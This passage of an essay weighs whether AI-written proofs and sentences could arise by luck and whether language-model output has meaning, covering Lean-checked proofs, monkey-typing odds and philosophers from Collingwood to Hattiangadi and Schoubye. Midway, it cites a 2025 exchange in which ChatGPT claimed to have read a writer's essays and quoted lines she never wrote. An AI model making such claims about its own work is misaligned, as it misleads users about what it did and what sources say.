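A proof checker such as Lean is much harder to satisfy by luck, because it accepts a proof only if every step follows from the earlier ones. In 2024 Brown and colleagues used Lean on 130 competition-style problems, and AI systems have since used it on a far larger scale. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem*, its model Claude took 11 days to write a computer-checkable proof of that theorem, which people had expected to take years. It produced checked proofs of 30,300 smaller theorems and used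 29,500 of them in the final version. These proofs show that a checker can handle more output than a person could read in time, but not what more sampling alone can do, because they were mostly steps in one long argument rather than repeated attempts at the same problem.

Some answers are quick to check even when they were hard to find. Fortune (2026) reports that an AI model resolved the Jacobian conjecture, a 1939 problem about polynomials, on a Sunday afternoon in July, and that the result was verified by the next morning. Philosophy essays and long-term forecasts have no comparable test, so if a model generates thousands of them, someone still has to read them to find the good ones.

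A checker that returns only "pass" or "fail" also treats a near miss like any other failure. Unlike cumulative selection, independent sampling starts over with each attempt. A system that uses error messages to repair a failed attempt can do better.

### Could a monkey have written the proof?

In December 2026 Anthropic published a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem. The problem concerns Hilbert spaces, which extend ordinary geometry to infinitely many dimensions, and operators, which are rules for moving the points of a space. In a space with finitely many dimensions (at least two, with complex coordinates), every linear operator sends some smaller subspace, such as a line through the origin, into itself. Mathematicians had long asked whether every bounded linear operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space does the same for some closed subspace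 other than the zero point and the whole space. Claude's paper constructs an operator that doesn't.

If the paper had 10,000 characters, a monkey with 27 keys would type it without error about once in 10^14,300 attempts. This overstates the monkey's chances, since the paper's source file is more than twice as long and full of symbols that a 27-key typewriter lacks.

But this is the wrong calculation, because many different texts would prove the same result, with different wording, notation or constructions, and any of them would have counted as a success. The monkey's chance of typing a proof is the sum of its chances of typing each of these texts.

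Nobody knows how many such texts there are, but Kontoyiannis's estimate of 0.863 bits per character implies that there are about 10^2,600 typical English texts of 10,000 characters. Even if every one of them were a valid proof, the monkey would succeed only about once in 10^11,700 attempts. Mathematical writing is not typical English, but even at two bits per character the odds would be about 1 in 10^8,300, so uniform typing is not a serious explanation for the paper.

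A model that does far better than a monkey can still succeed by luck. If it had a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a proof on each attempt, at least one of 3,000 independent attempts would succeed about 95% of the time, and Lean could identify the correct proof. To judge how lucky a success was, we would need to know how many attempts failed.

The model also had a good starting point. *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) reports that Claude was already working on the invariant subspace problem when, on 5 November, it read a construction from an OpenAI result of the previous month on a related but easier question. OpenAI's construction keeps its building blocks separate, while Claude's joins copies of the same block with small disturbances. An internal Anthropic model had the proof by 14 November, and the company's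 researchers then read and confirmed it.

The paper came with a Lean version. Lean can confirm that a theorem follows from its definitions, but not that it is the theorem people meant to prove, and Matemáticas y sus fronteras notes small differences between the paper and the Lean version. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) therefore checked the formal statement and rebuilt the proof. It found that the statement expresses the Hilbert-space problem, and the proof passed three separate checking programs. When the auditors dropped the requirement that the subspaces be closed, which makes the statement false, Lean rejected the proof.

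These checks establish that the proof is valid, and the odds rule out a typing monkey as its author. The checks don't establish whether Claude understands the proof, because Lean examines only the file and would have accepted the same one from a monkey.

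## Does a text mean anything if nobody meant it?

Human readers tend to want more from a text than Lean checks for. If a monkey types "Madrid is the capital of Spain", it doesn't understand the sentence or mean anything by it. Philosophers disagree about whether the sentence itself means anything.

A person's words can also have a meaning the person didn't intend. If a man says "Tuesday" when he is thinking of Thursday, the word still means Tuesday. *Consciousness, normativity, and intrinsic meaning in large language models* (Krzanowski, 2025) describes a person who copies Egyptian hieroglyphs without being able to read them. An Egyptologist can read the copy, but the copier isn't telling anyone anything.

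Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, make the same distinction for language models. They also use the sentence about Madrid as their example, given as an answer by Claude. They ask whether the sentence has its ordinary meaning and leave aside whether Claude means anything by it.

### Meaning and intention

The philosopher R. G. Collingwood argued in *The Principles of Art* (1938) that nobody can produce art by accident. Some people had objected that a monkey with a typewriter would eventually produce the complete text of Shakespeare. Collingwood replied that they were wrongly treating Shakespeare's works as the letters printed in a book. He thought a work of art was something the artist imagined, and that the letters only help a reader imagine it again.

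Collingwood was writing about art, but Knapp and Michaels made a similar claim about all language in *Against Theory* (1982). They imagine a walker on a beach who finds a stanza by Wordsworth written in the sand. A wave then leaves the second stanza below the first. The walker may suspect that somebody is behind it, perhaps Wordsworth's ghost or the sea itself. If the walker decides that the waves made the marks by accident, Knapp and Michaels say, the marks no longer count as words and only look like them. They would become words again if scientists surfaced in a submarine and cheered because their experiment had worked.

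Intentionalism is the view that a text means something only if someone meant something by it. It implies that a monkey's *Hamlet* is not a play, or even a series of sentences, however closely it matches the printed edition.

In June 2023 *Critical Inquiry*, which had published the essay, revisited the essay's beach example in *Again Theory*, a forum on language models. Ted Underwood, who studies literature with computers, took the other side in *The Empirical Triumph of Theory*. He argued that the success of models built without any account of intention supports theories that treat meaning as collective. An intentionalist could reply that the intentions of millions of writers left patterns in their texts, and that a program could learn those patterns without anybody having meant its output.

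Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, give the most explicit intentionalist argument about language models:

1. An expression has a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces it has suitable intentions and beliefs.
2. Language models don't have such intentions and beliefs.
3. Their outputs therefore have no literal meaning.

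Hattiangadi and Schoubye defend the first premise with ambiguous sentences. Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for the flying animal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that Sita has said something false. If so, her intention determines which kind of bat her word refers to, even though her listeners would naturally take it to mean the other kind. Intentions also seem to determine who "she" is in "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", and whether "Malik is quite tall" compares Malik with other five-year-olds or with everyone.

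These cases show that an intention can determine which of a sentence's existing meanings applies, but not that a sentence is meaningless without an intention. Some sentences, such as "Seven is a prime number", leave little for an intention to determine. Hattiangadi and Schoubye therefore add a more general argument. Marks and sounds mean nothing in themselves, and the conventions that give them meaning are arbitrary and vary from place to place. "There is something in the boot" is usually about a car in Britain and about footwear in Canada. To use a word with a conventional meaning, they argue, a speaker has to pick out one set of conventions, which requires some beliefs about what the words mean. These beliefs can be implicit, as a small child's are.

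To support the second premise, they point out that tokens often don't correspond to words and that training rewards a model only for predicting tokens. They also say that "bat" has the same vector (the list of numbers that represents a token inside the model) whichever kind of bat the text is about.

That is true only at the first step. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner 2026) explains that the model revises each token's vector layer by layer using the surrounding text, so "bat" can have different vectors in a sentence about caves and one about cricket. It also warns against the "redescription fallacy" of inferring that because a model was trained to predict tokens, it can do nothing else. Neither point shows that models have communicative intentions, but a description of their training can't rule them out either.

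Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that the outputs seem meaningful and that people learn from them. If an ant's trail spelled out the sentence about the bat, Sita would read it automatically, even if she knew an ant had made it. She would be pretending that a competent speaker of English had written it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call a meaning assigned in this way "ersatz meaning". Similarly, a user who asks a chatbot whether any mammals can fly, and gets an answer about bats, will assume that the bats are animals, because that reading fits the question and is more likely to teach the user something.

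The pretence is useful only when the text comes from the right source. A monkey is as likely to type "Bats can sew" as "Bats can fly", so a reader who believed its sentences would learn nothing about bats. Training makes a language model much more likely to produce the true sentence. Ersatz meaning can therefore explain how people learn from a model only when combined with the fact that the model's sentences are often true when read in the ordinary way.

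Stone and Stojnić think that the meaning is real. They discuss a 2025 exchange in which ChatGPT told the writer Amanda Guinzburg that it had read her essays, and attributed to them lines she had never written. We can call those statements false only if we take the words to mean what they normally mean. But the exchange doesn't settle the disagreement, because Hattiangadi and Schoubye can agree that the statements are false on their most natural interpretation, and add that the reader supplies that interpretation.

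Stone and Stojnić's other argument is harder to answer. They call meaning "a low bar", which words meet through social conventions and the mechanics of producing speech. They also note that even people produce sentences that differ from what they have in mind. The man who says "Tuesday" by mistake is an example. An intentionalist can reply that he was at least trying to speak English.

### Is the text enough?

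The philosophers Nelson Goodman and Catherine Elgin held that a work is no more than its text. In 1986 they discussed Borges's story "Pierre Menard, Author of the *Quixote*", in which a modern French writer composes passages that match *Don Quixote* word for word. The narrator considers Menard's version a different and richer work. Goodman and Elgin said that Menard only made another copy of the text, as a photocopier could. In their view, a replica typed by one of infinitely many monkeys would be as much an instance of *Don Quixote* as Cervantes's own manuscript. Goodman wrote elsewhere that a monkey's copy is open to all the same interpretations.

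The French literary theorist Gérard Genette accused Goodman of begging the question. The monkey's copy counts as *Don Quixote* only if a work is nothing more than its text, which is the point in dispute. Collingwood's remark about printed letters has the opposite fault, since it persuades only people who already think a work is more than its text.

The philosopher Jorge Gracia asked who the author of a monkey's *Hamlet* would be. The monkey seems a poor candidate because it intended nothing. The author might be the person who finds the typescript and recognises the play, but then the text would have no author if nobody found it. It might be Shakespeare, with the monkey as his agent, but the monkey could have typed the play before Shakespeare was born, or in a world where he never existed. Perhaps a text doesn't need an author. Goodman and Elgin could accept that, but an intentionalist would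 say that the typescript is not a text.

Computer-checkable proofs are a good case for the view that the text alone is enough to give it meaning, since the rules of the proof checker Lean determine what each symbol does, whoever typed it. But people chose those rules, and they chose to run the file through Lean. In ordinary writing, the letters alone don't determine the language. If a monkey types "gift", it could be the English word for a present or the German word for poison.

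Longer texts make sense in fewer existing languages, and Spanish is presumably the only one in which the whole of *Don Quixote* does. But Hattiangadi and Schoubye, following the philosopher David Lewis, point out that there are also infinitely many possible languages, in which the same marks could mean anything. Choosing Spanish over all of these means appealing to the people who speak it, so the text alone is not quite enough to determine its meaning.

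If we take the language as given, this view is easy to apply to language models. A passage of *Harry Potter* that a model reproduces exactly is a copy of that passage, whatever happened inside the model. The nearly complete novel that Cooper and colleagues extracted is a less clear case, because Goodman's test for a copy was identical spelling and the extracted text contained some errors. A new sentence means whatever it means in English, whether a model or a monkey produced it. Intentionalism also treats the monkey and the model alike, but on that view the sentence means nothing in either case.

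### Words with a history

Hilary Putnam opened *Reason, Truth and History* (1981) with an ant whose trail in the sand happens to look like Winston Churchill. The ant has never seen Churchill and has not drawn him. Putnam added that a trail in the shape of the words WINSTON CHURCHILL would not refer to him either, although the same shape does refer to him in a book. Something other than shape must therefore make the words in the book refer to Churchill.

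According to externalism, much of a text's meaning comes from the history of its words. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) illustrates this with a student called Luke, who has read a single sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, which wrongly credits him with Kurt Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. Luke repeats the sentence in a text message. His only substantial belief about "Peano" is true of Gödel, yet what he writes is a false statement about Peano, not a true one about Gödel. The name refers to Peano because Luke got it from people whose use of it goes back to Peano. If ants left the same sentence in the sand, it would not be about anybody, because it would have no such link to Peano.

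Mandelkern and Linzen use this to answer the common argument that a language model learns only from strings of symbols, and symbols alone can't determine what they refer to. They reply that the strings are more than bare symbols because people have used them to talk about things. A model's "Peano" could inherit its reference from those people, as Luke's does, even if nothing in the model gives it access to that history.

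A monkey's "Peano" has no such history, so externalism can distinguish the two cases. But not every link with human writing is enough. A typist that chose each letter only by how often it follows the previous one in English would depend on English writing, but if it typed "Peano", nobody's use of that name would explain why. A language model produces the name largely because people have written about Peano.

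Mandelkern and Linzen think that whether a model's words refer depends on whether the model belongs to a community of speakers. They don't claim to have proved that models' words refer, and say only that models look closer to Luke than to the ants.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that a word's history is not enough to give it reference when a model uses it. Saul Kripke, one of the founders of externalism, held that a person who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they heard it from. Somebody who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark is not using it to refer to the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen suggest that the required intention is very slight, perhaps only a general one to take part in the language. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that people also need specific intentions to settle ambiguities, and that models lack even slight intentions.

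Kripke's example shows that a new intention can break the chain, but not that every link in an unbroken chain needs an intention. According to Millière and Buckner, Steffen Koch argues that a model's design takes the place of the intention, since engineers build the model to continue the patterns of earlier use. Jessica Pepp drops the requirement and holds that mechanical repetition can pass a reference on.

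Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald (2024) compare language models to photocopiers. A photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* is meaningful although the machine intends nothing, and they argue that a model's output likewise derives its meaning from human writing. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that a photocopier preserves what Carson wrote, while a model composes new sentences. They also imagine a community whose language has the same sentences as English, in the same patterns, but with very different meanings. A model trained on that community's writing would have the same weights and outputs as one trained on English, so they conclude that models respond to statistical patterns and not to meaning.

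That is a problem for Lederman and Mahowald, who say that models are causally sensitive to whether a text is intelligible. It is less of a problem for externalists, because Putnam described a similar case involving people. On his Twin Earth, the stuff in the rivers looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical composition. Before anyone there knows any chemistry, people use the word "water" just as we once did, but it refers to their liquid, not ours. If people with matching beliefs can use the same word to refer to different things, two identical models could also produce words with different meanings.

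Names that a model invents are harder to explain, as Lederman and Mahowald themselves point out. Suppose a model draws a castle out of keyboard characters and calls the left tower "Brindle". Nobody has used the name for that tower before, so the model can't have inherited its reference. Lederman and Mahowald suggest that if beliefs and intentions are the most workable explanation of a model's behaviour, the model has them, including the intention to name the tower. Pepp proposes that models may have a simpler ability to keep a particular object in mind. A third possibility is that "Brindle" refers to nothing until the user starts calling the tower that. The problem affects only a small part of what models write, since most of their words are old ones.

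Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill (2022) defend models without relying on reference. They argue that a concept such as "justice" gets its meaning mainly from its connections with other concepts, which a model can learn from text. A monkey that typed "justice" would have learned no such connections. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that a pattern of connections doesn't fix a meaning, since an electrical circuit can follow the same rules as the word "and" without expressing anything.

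### Monkeys and parrots

People often call language models "stochastic parrots", a phrase that Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues introduced in 2021. They defined a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together" sequences of words from its training data, using information about how likely they are to combine but "without any reference to meaning". Unlike a typing monkey, a stochastic parrot works with words that people have used, and an externalist needs that connection for the output to mean anything.

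The phrase "without any reference to meaning" describes how a model produces text. The text may still have meaning, as a photocopy can even though the photocopier takes no account of it. Bender and colleagues had another reason to deny that the text has meaning. They took meaning to be "grounded in communicative intent", which is close to Hattiangadi and Schoubye's first premise. Underwood (2021), in *latent spaces of culture*, objected that in historical subjects it is far from obvious that all meaning comes down to intentional communication.

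Margaret Mitchell, one of the paper's authors, says in *No, “AI” is not a Stochastic Parrot* (March 2026) that the phrase was meant to expose a mistake in reasoning. People associate fluent language with intelligence, so they conclude that a fluent model must be intelligent. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, a critical reply, treats this as the authors' goal rather than something their argument establishes, and adds that it depends on what counts as intelligence. Mitchell is right that fluency alone doesn't prove intelligence, but the warning is about what we can infer about the model. A sentence could have its ordinary meaning even if the model understood nothing.

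Millière and Buckner conclude that the debate about meaning depends on prior commitments about what gives words their meaning, and that these also determine which evidence is relevant. Experiments can still help with part of the debate. To find out whether a model represents something, researchers can look for information about it in the model's internal activity, then remove that information and see whether the output changes. In one study, erasing information about singular and plural made a model worse at matching verbs to their subjects. It is much harder to show that a model represents bats or Peano than to show that it represents a feature of grammar.

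Similar experiments might one day show that models have something like communicative intentions, which would undermine Hattiangadi and Schoubye's second premise. Such experiments could not test the first premise, because it is a claim about what meaning requires, which philosophers were already debating before language models existed.
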